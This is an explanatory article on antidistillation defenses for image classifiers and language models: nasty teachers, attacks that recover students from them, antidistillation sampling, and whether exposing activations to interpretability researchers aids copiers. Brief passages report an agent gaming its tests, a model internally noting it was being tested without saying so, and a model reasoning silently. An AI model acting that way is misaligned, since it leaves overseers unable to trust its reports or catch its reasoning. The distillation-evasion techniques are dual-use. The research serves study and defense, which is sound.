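# Can antidistillation defenses protect a model's exposed representations?

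## What can a copier learn from a model's outputs, and what do its internals add?

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to turn a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. Anyone who can query a model and keep the answers can also train a student on them. A copier, meaning someone who does this without the owner's permission, can acquire capabilities for much less than the owner spent on them. Antidistillation defenses try to make this copying less effective. Some retrain the teacher so that students learn poorly from its outputs, and others alter the outputs before a customer sees them.

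Most of this work concerns outputs. A neural network also computes many intermediate numbers on the way to an answer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of these inner computations, would like to see those numbers in closed models, whose owners keep the weights private. If an owner shares them, any copier among the researchers gets a second kind of training material. Nobody appears to have published a test of antidistillation defenses on the exposed internal vectors of a large language model, so the evidence is indirect and comes from image classifiers, the text that language models produce, and embedding services, which sell vectors that represent a customer's text.

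### How a student learns from soft labels

The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who used the example of a photograph of a BMW. Suppose an image classifier has three classes, BMW, garbage truck and carrot, and for this photograph it computes the raw scores 10, 4 and 0. These scores are its logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

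$$q_i(T) = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}},$$

where $v_i$ is the logit for class $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, ordinarily 1. At $T=1$ the BMW gets 99.75%, the truck 0.25% and the carrot 0.005%. A human label would record only that the picture shows a BMW. The probabilities, known as soft labels, also record that a BMW looks a good deal more like a truck than like a carrot, and Hinton and colleagues argued that such relations reveal a lot about how the teacher generalizes.

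Differences among tiny probabilities barely affect a training loss, however, which is the reason for raising the temperature. At $T=5$ the same logits give 70%, 21% and 9%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a student scores the BMW correctly but swaps the truck and the carrot, its divergence is about 0.010 at $T=1$ and 0.092 at $T=5$, roughly nine times as large.

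The full loss is a weighted sum. With $p$ for the student's probabilities, $y$ for the true label and $\alpha$ for the balance between the two terms, it reads

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\big(-\log p_y(1)\big) \;+\; \alpha\,T^2 \sum_i q_i(T)\,\log\frac{q_i(T)}{p_i(T)}.$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the true label. The second is the divergence between the teacher's soft labels and the student's, both at temperature $T$. The gradients from soft labels shrink as $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ keeps the balance between the two terms from changing with temperature. Hinton and colleagues wrote the second term as a cross-entropy, which differs from the divergence only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student. They generally got their best results with a much lower weight on the true labels than on the soft ones.

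"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller network trained alone made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected its bias against the missing class, though they tuned that correction on the test set. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits. This is a concern for a model's owner because a copier can gain abilities that its queries didn't cover.

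### Text, logits and activations

A language model is also a classifier. At each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, then picks the next one. A copier can train on outputs taken at several depths.

Text is the shallowest signal. The copier collects prompts and responses and trains the student to predict each token the teacher wrote. The text doesn't show the probabilities the teacher gave to other tokens, so only the first term of the loss remains, with the teacher's token replacing the true label.

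Logits, or the probabilities computed from them, restore the second term. In Qwen3 models they cover about 151,000 possible tokens at each position, but developers commonly store only the largest, typically 128 (Guigon, Dixon and Sander, 2026, *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*). Outsiders seldom get that many. According to *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), the APIs of most widely deployed language models at best expose log-probabilities of output tokens.

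Activations are the vectors a network computes at its inner layers. A small model with 28 layers and 1,536 numbers per vector produces about 43,000 numbers for every token. The network computes the logits by multiplying the last vector by a fixed matrix. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *OPRD* that a student can reproduce the teacher's output probabilities exactly while its final vector still differs from the teacher's in directions that this matrix and the softmax erase. Matching outputs also doesn't directly constrain the earlier layers.

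To use activations, the copier penalizes the distance between the student's vector and the teacher's on the same input. The difficulty is that the student is usually smaller and its vectors shorter. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, solved this for image classifiers by adding a regressor, a small extra map from the student's layer into the teacher's space, which trains along with the student. In its common linear form the loss is

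$$L_{\text{act}} = \left\| \frac{h_T}{\|h_T\|} - \frac{W h_S}{\|W h_S\|} \right\|^2,$$

where $h_T$ and $h_S$ are the teacher's and student's activations and $W$ is the learned projection. For a teacher of width 2,560 and a student of width 640, the smaller of the two students Guigon and colleagues trained, $W$ has 2,560 rows and 640 columns. The copier needs no idea of what any coordinate of the teacher's vector stands for, because training finds the map, and the student drops $W$ when training ends. That last step may waste something. *KDFP* (2026) raises the possibility that the projection absorbs part of the knowledge meant for the student and takes it along when it goes.

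The two recent language-model studies disagree about how much activations add in practice, probably in good part because their set-ups differ. Yang and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter student write its own solutions to competition mathematics problems, then trained it to bring its activations at all 28 layers closer to the teacher's on the same text. On the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics contest, the student's score rose from 32.9% to 49.8%, compared with 50.8% for the teacher and 47.1% for the best method that used only output probabilities. On the 2025 contest, it beat output-only training by just 0.6 points. The teacher had been made by further training the same model the student started from, so their activations agreed closely from the start, an advantage few copiers of a closed model will have.

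Guigon and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained students from random initial weights with a 3.4-billion-parameter teacher and gave each method the same computing budget. Their larger student's log-perplexity on held-out web text (lower is better) was 2.639 with no teacher, 2.609 with the teacher's logits, and 2.608 or 2.607 with activations from one middle layer added, so nearly all the improvement came from the logits. Downstream tests of reasoning and common sense showed no consistent gain.

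Neither study measured what activations add to text alone, which is all an outside copier has today. Activations would probably add more to text than to logits, since logits already carry much of the same information, but this is inference. Yang and colleagues also compared two Qwen3 models of different depth and width. When projected into eight dimensions, the models' activations had a cosine similarity of 95%, which fell to 77% at the full 2,048 dimensions. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a copier with an unrelated student model could use only a small part of the exposed vectors, and would need no more than that.

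### How researchers read activations

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token has a vector that every layer reads and adds to. An activation is the state of that vector at a given layer. It contains what the model has computed so far about the token and its context, but a person sees only a long list of unlabeled numbers.

A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors that corresponds to something a person can name, such as French text. The feature is active when the activation points strongly along that direction. Networks appear to use many more features than their vectors have coordinates. This is possible because only a few features are active at a time and their directions need not be perpendicular. A single coordinate therefore rarely means anything by itself.

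Researchers usually use sparse autoencoders to find features without deciding in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes an activation $h$, computes a long list of feature values $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation as $\hat h = W_d f + b_d$. It is trained to rebuild activations accurately while using few features at once. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, includes such analyses, and *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of that card, lists features with names such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Exposing feature values can compromise secrecy because anyone who also has the matrix $W_d$ can use the second equation to rebuild an approximation of the activation.

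A linear probe starts with a property the researcher chooses. The researcher gathers examples with and without it, then fits a weight vector $w$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ separates them. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) described probes that detect, in real time, when an AI agent is gaming its tests instead of doing the task. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that probes reading Claude Sonnet 4's activations at every layer flagged harmful content about as well under attack as a separate language model fine-tuned for the job.

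### What an outside researcher might see

Outsiders see very little of this when the model is closed. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations use black-box access, in which evaluators send queries and read the replies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers went further and gave METR, an independent evaluator, their most capable internal models with the raw reasoning traces. These traces are still only text, which the model writes step by step before its final answer.

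An owner willing to expose internals could return activations on prompts the researcher chooses, the values of sparse-autoencoder features on those prompts, or descriptions in words. The last option became practical in May 2026, when Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in plain English and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Outsiders can try the method on several open models through a public viewer. Descriptions reveal some of a vector's content, even if they may look safer to release, because the training rewards descriptions from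 which another network can recover the vector.

OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire is the clearest recent case of outsiders working on a closed model's internals. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside the company to analyze model internals during training, under agreements OpenAI announced on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols include a secure on-site environment, and the findings will go mainly to OpenAI staff, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the step but thought it looked much like contract work. The arrangement does not provide an interface that any qualified researcher could query.

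Demand for such access is growing nonetheless. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a reader of transcripts to catch.

### Why owners worry

Owners worry that internal access weakens security in general. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that activations and gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer a model, possibly even to recover some of its parameters. Owners have also recently experienced large-scale copying.

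In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others had it grade work against a rubric, which produces a training signal for reinforcement learning. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. The attribution rests mostly on Anthropic's own records, such as IP addresses and request metadata, though industry partners corroborated it in some cases.

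In September 2026, three US agencies made a broader accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI alongside the three laboratories in Anthropic's account. They said the companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies recommended, among other measures, that US companies subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers. They also said that copiers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

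Everything Anthropic lists is text. The routes in the advisory, chiefly commercial interfaces, cloud platforms, resellers and shared subscriptions, provide a model's outputs but not its activations. The campaigns are therefore good evidence that copiers will make great efforts to get outputs, but no evidence either way about how much they would gain from activations, which nobody was offering them.

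## How does a nasty teacher mislead its students, and has the defense survived testing?

An early defense against distillation alters a model's soft labels. In *Undistillable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021) retrained image classifiers to still rank the right class first but spread the remaining probability in a misleading way, and called such a model a nasty teacher. These classifiers sort small pictures into at most 200 categories, so the results are of only historical interest for today's language models. The attacks on the defense matter more now, because some of the weaknesses they exposed reappear in its successors.

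### Training a model against its twin

The owner trains a classifier in the ordinary way and freezes it. This network is the twin. The owner then trains another classifier, normally with the same architecture, to become the nasty teacher. Ma and colleagues call the procedure self-undermining knowledge distillation, and its loss is

$$L_{\text{nasty}} = -\log n_y(1) \;-\; \omega\,T_A^2 \sum_i n_i(T_A)\,\log\frac{n_i(T_A)}{a_i(T_A)},$$

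where $n$ stands for the nasty teacher's probabilities, $a$ for the twin's, $y$ for the true class and $T_A$ for the temperature. The first term, the classification loss or cross-entropy, keeps the model accurate. The sum is the divergence between the nasty teacher's soft labels and the twin's. A student imitating the twin would make this divergence small. The minus sign reverses that aim, so the loss falls as the two sets of soft labels move apart.

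The weight $\omega$ sets the trade-off between the teacher's accuracy and its protection. Divergence has no upper limit, so a large weight would let it overwhelm the classification loss. Ma and colleagues used 0.004 for CIFAR-10, 0.005 for CIFAR-100 and 0.01 for Tiny-ImageNet, which are image datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes respectively. Raising the weight hurt students more but also lowered the teacher's accuracy.

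The temperature $T_A$ sets how soft the probabilities are when training pushes them away from the twin's. A higher temperature magnifies small probabilities, so a false resemblance can be nearly invisible in the model's ordinary output but prominent in the softened labels that a student trains on.

Suppose a model must classify a picture of a cat as a cat, dog or truck. A normal teacher might compute logits of 6, 2 and 0 for these classes, and a nasty one 6, 0 and 5. Both answer "cat". At a temperature of 4, the normal teacher's soft labels are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, while the nasty teacher's are 0.50, 0.11 and 0.39, so a student of the nasty teacher learns that this cat looks much more like a truck than like a dog. These numbers exaggerate the effect. With a weight of 0.004 on the divergence term, the nasty logits would add about 0.3 to the cross-entropy, while the divergence term would subtract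 only about 0.01 from the loss. Training would therefore favor distortions that raise the cross-entropy less and leave the right class further ahead.

Ma and colleagues found this pattern in real nasty teachers. When they plotted softened outputs for CIFAR-10 pictures, the nasty teacher's outputs had several peaks where the normal network's had one. They concluded that the training mainly changes the final layer, which matters for whether the defense protects hidden layers.

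### What happened to the students

Ma and colleagues distilled students from each nasty teacher with the ordinary loss, with 90% of the weight on the soft labels and 10% on the true ones. They compared every student with an identical network trained on the true labels alone.

On CIFAR-10, the nasty teacher, an 18-layer network called ResNet-18, scored 94.6%, compared with 95.1% for its normal counterpart. The nasty teacher's four students scored 1.7 to 4.3 points lower than the same networks trained alone, while students of a normal teacher scored 0.2 to 1.1 points higher.

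The harm was greater on CIFAR-100. ShuffleNetV2, a small network designed to use little compute, scored 71.2% alone, 74.2% with a normal ResNet-18 as its teacher and 64.5% with a nasty one. MobileNetV2, also a small network, dropped from 69.1% to between 1.6% and 3.5%, depending on the teacher, when guessing would give 1%. Ma and colleagues suggest that light networks depend more on a teacher's guidance. That can't fully explain the drop, since ShuffleNetV2 is also light and lost only 7 to 12 points. MobileNetV2's near-chance scores look more like a complete failure of training, which a copier would notice at once.

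The teachers paid little for this. Six of the seven lost less than 2 points of accuracy, and the seventh, on Tiny-ImageNet, lost 2.6.

The students' losses overstate the protection, however. A copier with labeled pictures can train a network without the teacher, and it has no reason to keep a student that does worse. The defense can therefore take away only the benefit of distillation from this copier, which was at most about 4 points in these experiments.

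A copier without data depends much more on the teacher. Ma and colleagues tried a data-free method, in which one network generates artificial pictures that draw strong responses from the teacher, and the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for those pictures. Using a nasty teacher instead of a normal one lowered the student's accuracy from 92.5% to 86.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.1% to 65.7% on CIFAR-100. These losses are real, but the copier still got a fairly accurate CIFAR-10 classifier without starting with any pictures.

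### How students recovered

Later in 2021, Kundu, Sun and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation*, looked for ways to limit the damage. Distilling a new student from a damaged one passed on the harm. The new student scored 71.0% on CIFAR-100, well below the 77.6% it would have reached if trained alone.

Keeping the soft labels away from most of the student did help. Kundu and colleagues attached a small extra classifier partway through the network and applied the teacher's loss there, while the true labels trained the final classifier. This works because a loss only adjusts the layers before the point where it applies, so the later layers never train directly on the false resemblances. A ResNet-18 student of a nasty ResNet-50 scored 77.2% on CIFAR-100 when it matched the soft labels after the first of its four blocks, compared with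 72.5% when it matched them at its final output. The finished design, which Kundu and colleagues called a skeptical student, applies the teacher's loss after the second block and adds self-distillation, in which the student's final classifier also trains an intermediate one. The copier can drop the extra classifiers after training.

With this design, MobileNetV2's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 7.1% to 66.6% under a nasty ResNet-18. The same network scored 69.2% when trained alone, so the student recovered most of the lost accuracy but gained nothing from the teacher. Some skeptical students beat their baselines. On Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet-18 reached 65.8%, compared with 63.1% alone. Self-distillation can raise accuracy without any outside teacher, though, so this gain may not have come from the nasty one.

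*Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) repairs the soft labels without changing the student's architecture. One of its methods softens the teacher's logits with a very high temperature, typically 50 or more, and mixes in the true label. In the cat example, the nasty teacher gives the truck 0.28 more probability than the dog at a temperature of 4, but only 0.03 more at 50. The false peak nearly disappears, so the smaller differences among the other classes become visible beside it, and the true label makes the cat the most probable class again.

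Their other method averages several misleading teachers. The copier uses the nasty loss to train a new model to diverge from the nasty teacher, then another to diverge from that one, and so on, up to four models in the sequence. Each has its own false peaks. Averaging dilutes peaks that appear in only one model and keeps the resemblances the models share. On CIFAR-100, averaging reduced the divergence from the original, normally trained teacher from 14.6 for a nasty ResNet-18 to 5.8.

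MobileNetV2 students of that nasty ResNet-18 reached 3.2% accuracy with ordinary distillation, 71.0% with the high temperature and 71.1% with the averaged models. The same network reached 68.9% alone and 72.8% with a normal teacher, so both methods seemed to restore just over half of the usual benefit. However, averaging requires true labels and full training for every model in the sequence, and a copier that can already train a network as good as the teacher has little reason to copy one. Jandial and colleagues also tried a small ShuffleNetV2 as the extra model, but it raised a ShuffleNetV2 student's accuracy only from 71.4% alone to 72.7%.

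A test without true labels is more worrying for an owner. In that test, a ShuffleNetV2 student using the high-temperature method scored 74.2% on CIFAR-100, higher than the same network trained on the true labels without a teacher. A nasty teacher has to stay accurate to be worth selling, so its top answers are still good labels, and a copier can train on those alone.

Jandial and colleagues also used their findings to build a stronger defense, in which they released a model from the sequence instead of the original nasty teacher. This model had more false peaks, which made it harder to learn from. On CIFAR-10, a ShuffleNetV2 student trained on it by ordinary distillation reached 73.2% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for one trained on the original nasty teacher. The new teacher's accuracy was 93.0%, about 2 points below a normal teacher's.

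### When does a teacher count as resistant?

All these comparisons depend on what a copier could have achieved without the teacher. *Markov Knowledge Distillation* (Yang and Ye, 2024) defines a network as distillable if some distillation method, using only the network's inputs and outputs, can produce a student more accurate than the same student trained alone with label smoothing. A network is distillation-resistant with respect to a specific method if that method cannot produce such a student. A teacher may therefore resist every published method and still be distillable by a new one.

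Label smoothing trains a model on the true labels after taking a small share of the probability, perhaps 10%, and spreading it evenly over all the classes. It often improves accuracy and needs no teacher. Ye, Mohajer Hamidi and Yang (2025) gave two reasons for using it as the baseline in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*. First, distillation turns into label smoothing as the temperature approaches infinity, so distillation from a useful teacher should do at least as well. Second, a copier has no incentive to use a teacher that can't beat label smoothing.

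The label-smoothing baseline casts doubt on the high-temperature attack. Soft labels at a temperature of 50 are nearly uniform, so mixing them with the true label is close to label smoothing. Some of the improvement over plain training may therefore not come from the teacher. When Ye and colleagues ran the attack on nasty teachers for CIFAR-100, its students scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below students trained with label smoothing in all four pairings. But Ye and colleagues used fixed settings, while Jandial and colleagues had searched for the best ones.

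Yang and Ye also introduced an attack called Markov distillation, which adds a trainable Markov transform. The transform moves fixed fractions of each class's probability to other classes. Because training sets those fractions, it can plausibly learn to undo a consistent distortion. They report that nasty teachers resisted the leading earlier methods but became fully distillable under this one.

The word "fully" overstates the results. In the 2025 tests, Markov distillation beat label smoothing in all six pairings with a nasty teacher. The margin was 1.5 points in the best case and about 0.9 in both Tiny-ImageNet cases. The other three margins were 0.05, 0.09 and 0.16 points, about the size of the variation between training runs. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-100. "Alone" means plain training in the two earlier studies and label smoothing in the 2025 one.

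| Study, attack and student | Alone | Ordinary distillation from a nasty teacher | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kundu and colleagues, extra classifier, MobileNetV2 | 69.24 | 7.13 | 66.62 |
| Jandial and colleagues, high temperature, MobileNetV2 | 68.90 | 3.15 | 71.01 |
| Jandial and colleagues, averaged models, MobileNetV2 | 68.90 | 3.15 | 71.06 |
| Ye and colleagues, Markov distillation, VGG-11 | 71.94 | 71.40 | 73.44 |
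| Ye and colleagues, Markov distillation, ShuffleNetV2 | 72.65 | 72.44 | 72.70 |

In the last two rows, ordinary distillation from a nasty teacher did almost no harm. The same was true of a ResNet-18 student trained on a nasty ResNet-50, which lost 0.35 points on CIFAR-100 in the 2025 tests, compared with 5.5 in Ma and colleagues' tests. The training recipes differed in several ways, but one likely cause is that the later students used a temperature of 4 instead of 20. Ma and colleagues had found that a higher student temperature generally made the damage worse. A copier could therefore avoid much of the damage with a routine choice of temperature.

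### Outputs that carry less information

Nasty training rearranges a teacher's soft labels, but they still vary from picture to picture, and an attack can put that variation to use. Ye and colleagues tried to remove it. They measured it with conditional mutual information,

$$I(X;\hat Y \mid Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{s_i}\right],$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probabilities for one picture and $s$ is the average of those probabilities over all pictures of the same class. Suppose that half the cat pictures get the soft labels 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for cat, dog and truck, and the other half get 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and each picture's divergence from it is about 0.05. These labels inform the student which cats look like dogs. If every cat got 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the divergence would be zero and the student would learn no more than from a smoothed label.

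A copier can magnify small differences by changing the temperature, and can use a different temperature for each class. Ye and colleagues therefore added the measure's largest value over a set range of temperatures to the classification loss. They found that, at some temperatures, the measure was much higher for nasty teachers and other older defenses than for their own models. They think this leftover information is why those defenses fail.

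With a teacher trained this way, none of seven distillation methods beat label smoothing on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet or ImageNet. The protected teachers were also slightly more accurate than ordinary ones. But the best attack trailed label smoothing by only 0.03 to 0.28 points, and Ye and colleagues tried thirteen strengths of label smoothing and kept one that beat every distilled student, which tilts the comparison toward their defense. A separate check on the closest CIFAR-100 pairing is stronger evidence for the defense, because label smoothing won with all five random seeds, by 0.09 to 0.27 points. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that a model trained this way is undistillable.

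A copier loses nothing by trying to distill a nasty teacher, and a copier without labels can still use the teacher's top answers. The baseline assumes that the copier has true labels. This is reasonable for image classification but much less so for long answers to open questions, where the teacher's answer may be the only one available.

### Successors for language models

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, applied the same measure to the logits of language models. They leave the teacher unchanged and multiply its logits by a learned matrix before release. One part of the training loss keeps the correct next token likely, and the other uses a proxy student, a small model that stands in for the unknown copier's student. The defender computes the direction in which the original logits would push the proxy's weights and trains the matrix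 so that the altered logits push them in a different direction. By the end of training the two directions were about 102 degrees apart, so the altered logits pushed slightly against the original direction.

The results were uneven. Fang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher on grade-school mathematics problems. Under one distillation method, a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 62.9% with the original logits but 51.0% with the altered ones, below the 58.8% it reached by training on the worked solutions alone. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 68.4% without a teacher and 70.2% to 71.7% with altered logits, depending on the method. The defense reduced that student's gain from the teacher but didn't eliminate it, so it failed Yang and Ye's test there. On a harder set of problems, all the students scored lower with the defense than without a teacher, but the defense also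 lowered the teacher's own accuracy by 3.4 points.

Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying logits by a matrix can't increase the information they carry about the input beyond the correct token, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the information decreases. If the matrix is invertible, the information stays exactly the same, because anyone who knows the matrix can recover the original logits. The trained matrices in the paper are the identity plus a low-rank correction, which is almost always invertible. The measured protection must then come mostly from misleading students that use the logits without correcting them, as all four distillation methods in the main tests did. A copier that trained a correcting transform along with the student, as in Markov distillation, would be a harder test.

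Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, came closer to the original nasty teacher by changing the language model itself. They fine-tune it with reinforcement learning to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{task}} - \beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T) + \eta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_C)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_T$ the original teacher, $\pi_C$ a proxy student and $D$ the divergence between two models' outputs. The task reward $R_{\text{task}}$ does the job that cross-entropy does in the nasty loss. The $\beta$ term keeps the model near its original self, and a positive $\eta$ drives it away from the proxy. Making $\eta$ negative produces the opposite, a teacher that is easier to learn from.

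Zhan and colleagues chose this approach after finding that ordinary distillation already often misleads students. They sampled several answers to each question from small models and compared the probabilities the teacher assigned to them. On one set of graduate-level questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher gave a wrong answer a higher probability than a right one for 66% of the prompts. Such errors become more common as the gap between teacher and student widens. Zhan and colleagues report that in tests on mathematics, factual questions and instruction-following, the altered teachers kept their abilities while the performance of students distilled from them collapsed. MobileNetV2 students had also collapsed under nasty teachers, until researchers changed how they trained the students.

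## How can a language model's text be made a poor training set?

A copier that collects only the teacher's text never trains on its probabilities, so the owner can interfere with the student's training only through the tokens the teacher writes. The text must also stay useful to paying customers. Most defenses use the many steps in a long answer where the teacher could write any of several tokens without changing the final result. Reasoning traces give the teacher the most freedom to do this, and a student learns far more from them than from an answer alone.

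### Choosing tokens that teach badly

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the teacher samples each token without changing its weights. The model's owner estimates how much training on each candidate token would harm a student's performance, then makes the more harmful candidates more likely. The owner doesn't know which model the copier will train, so the estimates use a proxy student.

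Let $\theta$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\theta)$ its loss on a task the owner wants to protect. Savani and colleagues measured this loss on clean traces the teacher had written for a held-out set of questions, so a low value means that the proxy predicts good reasoning well. Suppose the proxy takes one training step of size $\eta$ on the token $x$ after the context $c$. Its weights become

$$\theta^{+} = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x \mid c),$$

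and for a small step its loss on the protected task changes by

$$\ell(\theta^{+}) - \ell(\theta) \approx \eta\,\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big\rangle.$$

If this inner product is positive, learning to write $x$ makes the student worse at the task.

Computing it directly would take a separate gradient for every candidate, and a vocabulary can hold 150,000 of them. The way out is that the same number has a second meaning. It is also the rate at which $\log p_\theta(x \mid c)$ changes as the weights move along $\nabla\ell$. The owner can therefore compute $\nabla\ell$ once, save one copy of the proxy that has moved slightly along it and another that has moved slightly the opposite way, and compare their probabilities:

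$$\hat\Delta(x \mid c) = \frac{\log p_{\theta+\epsilon\nabla\ell}(x \mid c) - \log p_{\theta-\epsilon\nabla\ell}(x \mid c)}{2\epsilon}.$$

One forward pass through each copy scores the whole vocabulary. A token scores high if the slightly damaged proxy gives it more probability than the slightly improved one. The teacher then samples from

$$q(x\mid c) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(x \mid c)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(x\mid c)\right),$$

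where $p_T$ is the teacher's own distribution, $\tau$ the temperature and $\lambda$ the strength of the defense. The log-probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant that the softmax removes, so this amounts to adding the scaled score to the teacher's logits.

In this example with invented numbers, the teacher is solving a word problem about Betty, who is saving for a wallet, and only three tokens could start its next sentence. The temperature is 1, $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

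| Next token | Teacher | Damaged proxy | Improved proxy | Score | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.70 | 0.594 | 0.606 | −1 | 0.44 |
| Now | 0.28 | 0.303 | 0.297 | +1 | 0.47 |
| Stingy | 0.02 | 0.103 | 0.097 | +3 | 0.09 |

For "Stingy", the logarithm of 0.103/0.097 is about 0.06, and dividing by 0.02 gives 3. The adjustment makes this odd word more than four times as likely, and with $\lambda$ at 1 its probability would reach 28%. The same adjustment has little effect where the teacher has one clear choice. If the teacher gives the right digit 99.9% and a wrong digit 0.1%, a score advantage of 3 for the wrong digit raises its probability to less than 0.5%. So arithmetic tends to stay correct while the wording around it degrades.

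The score describes one proxy taking one training step on one token. A real student takes many steps, usually with a different architecture, so experiments are needed to test whether the harm carries over.

### What happened to the students, and to the text

Savani and colleagues protected a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model as the student. They tested on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects). For comparison, they raised the teacher's sampling temperature, which also makes its text worse.

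On MMLU, the teacher scored 72%, and a student trained on its ordinary output reached up to 52%. When a higher temperature lowered the teacher's accuracy by 4%, the student still reached about 52%. When antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by the same 4%, the student dropped to as low as 40%. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher from 90% to 89% and the student from 65% to 56%, while a higher temperature that lowered the teacher equally did not reduce the student's accuracy. On MATH, antidistillation sampling also caused large losses for the student and fairly small ones for the teacher.

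To see whether students still gained from the teacher, Savani and colleagues gave the undistilled student a few worked examples in its prompt and used its score as a baseline. On GSM8K, they could push the distilled student below this baseline while the teacher still scored 70%. With temperature alone, the teacher's score had to fall to 20%. Few customers would accept a drop from 90% to 70% on grade-school arithmetic. At settings an owner might realistically use, distillation apparently still helped the copier, but less.

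Two checks suggest that the method works for the reason the derivation gives. During distillation, the student's loss fell on the altered traces but rose on held-out clean ones, so it was learning from the altered text while getting worse at the task. Savani and colleagues also shuffled the scores randomly among the tokens and flipped their signs, which kept the size of the disturbance but removed the information the scores carried, and the real scores proved more useful. Results were broadly similar when the teacher, proxy and student all came from the Qwen family or all from the Llama family. Every student learned by imitation alone, without the reinforcement learning that a copier might add afterward. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that the defense is substantially weaker against a copier that adapts its training.

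The teacher's accuracy is a poor measure of how its text reads. Savani and colleagues appended a "Final Answer" heading after each trace ended, let the model fill in the answer, and graded only that. At a setting where the teacher scored 82%, a sample trace about Betty reads normally until the final sentence, where "Stingy Betty needs" five dollars more. At 71%, a trace about a painter opens by repeating the word "fiber", describes its main role as providing XML-RPC requests, and then solves the problem correctly. At 28%, the text is mostly nonsense in two languages. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) uses the term "anti-distillation hacking" for this pattern, in which the answer stays correct while the reasoning becomes incoherent.

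### Building the defense into the last layer

Antidistillation sampling needs the proxy running beside the teacher for every token. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, moved that work into training. Their method, whose name stands for defensive output generation, fine-tunes only the teacher's last layer, the matrix that turns the final activation into logits. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(P\,\|\,P_i\big),$$

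where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on correct answers, $P$ the teacher's softened probabilities, $P_i$ those of the $i$-th proxy student and $D$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the nasty-teacher loss with proxy students in place of the twin. One addition suits it to reasoning models: the divergence term applies only to tokens inside the reasoning, so training doesn't push the final answer away from what a student would expect.

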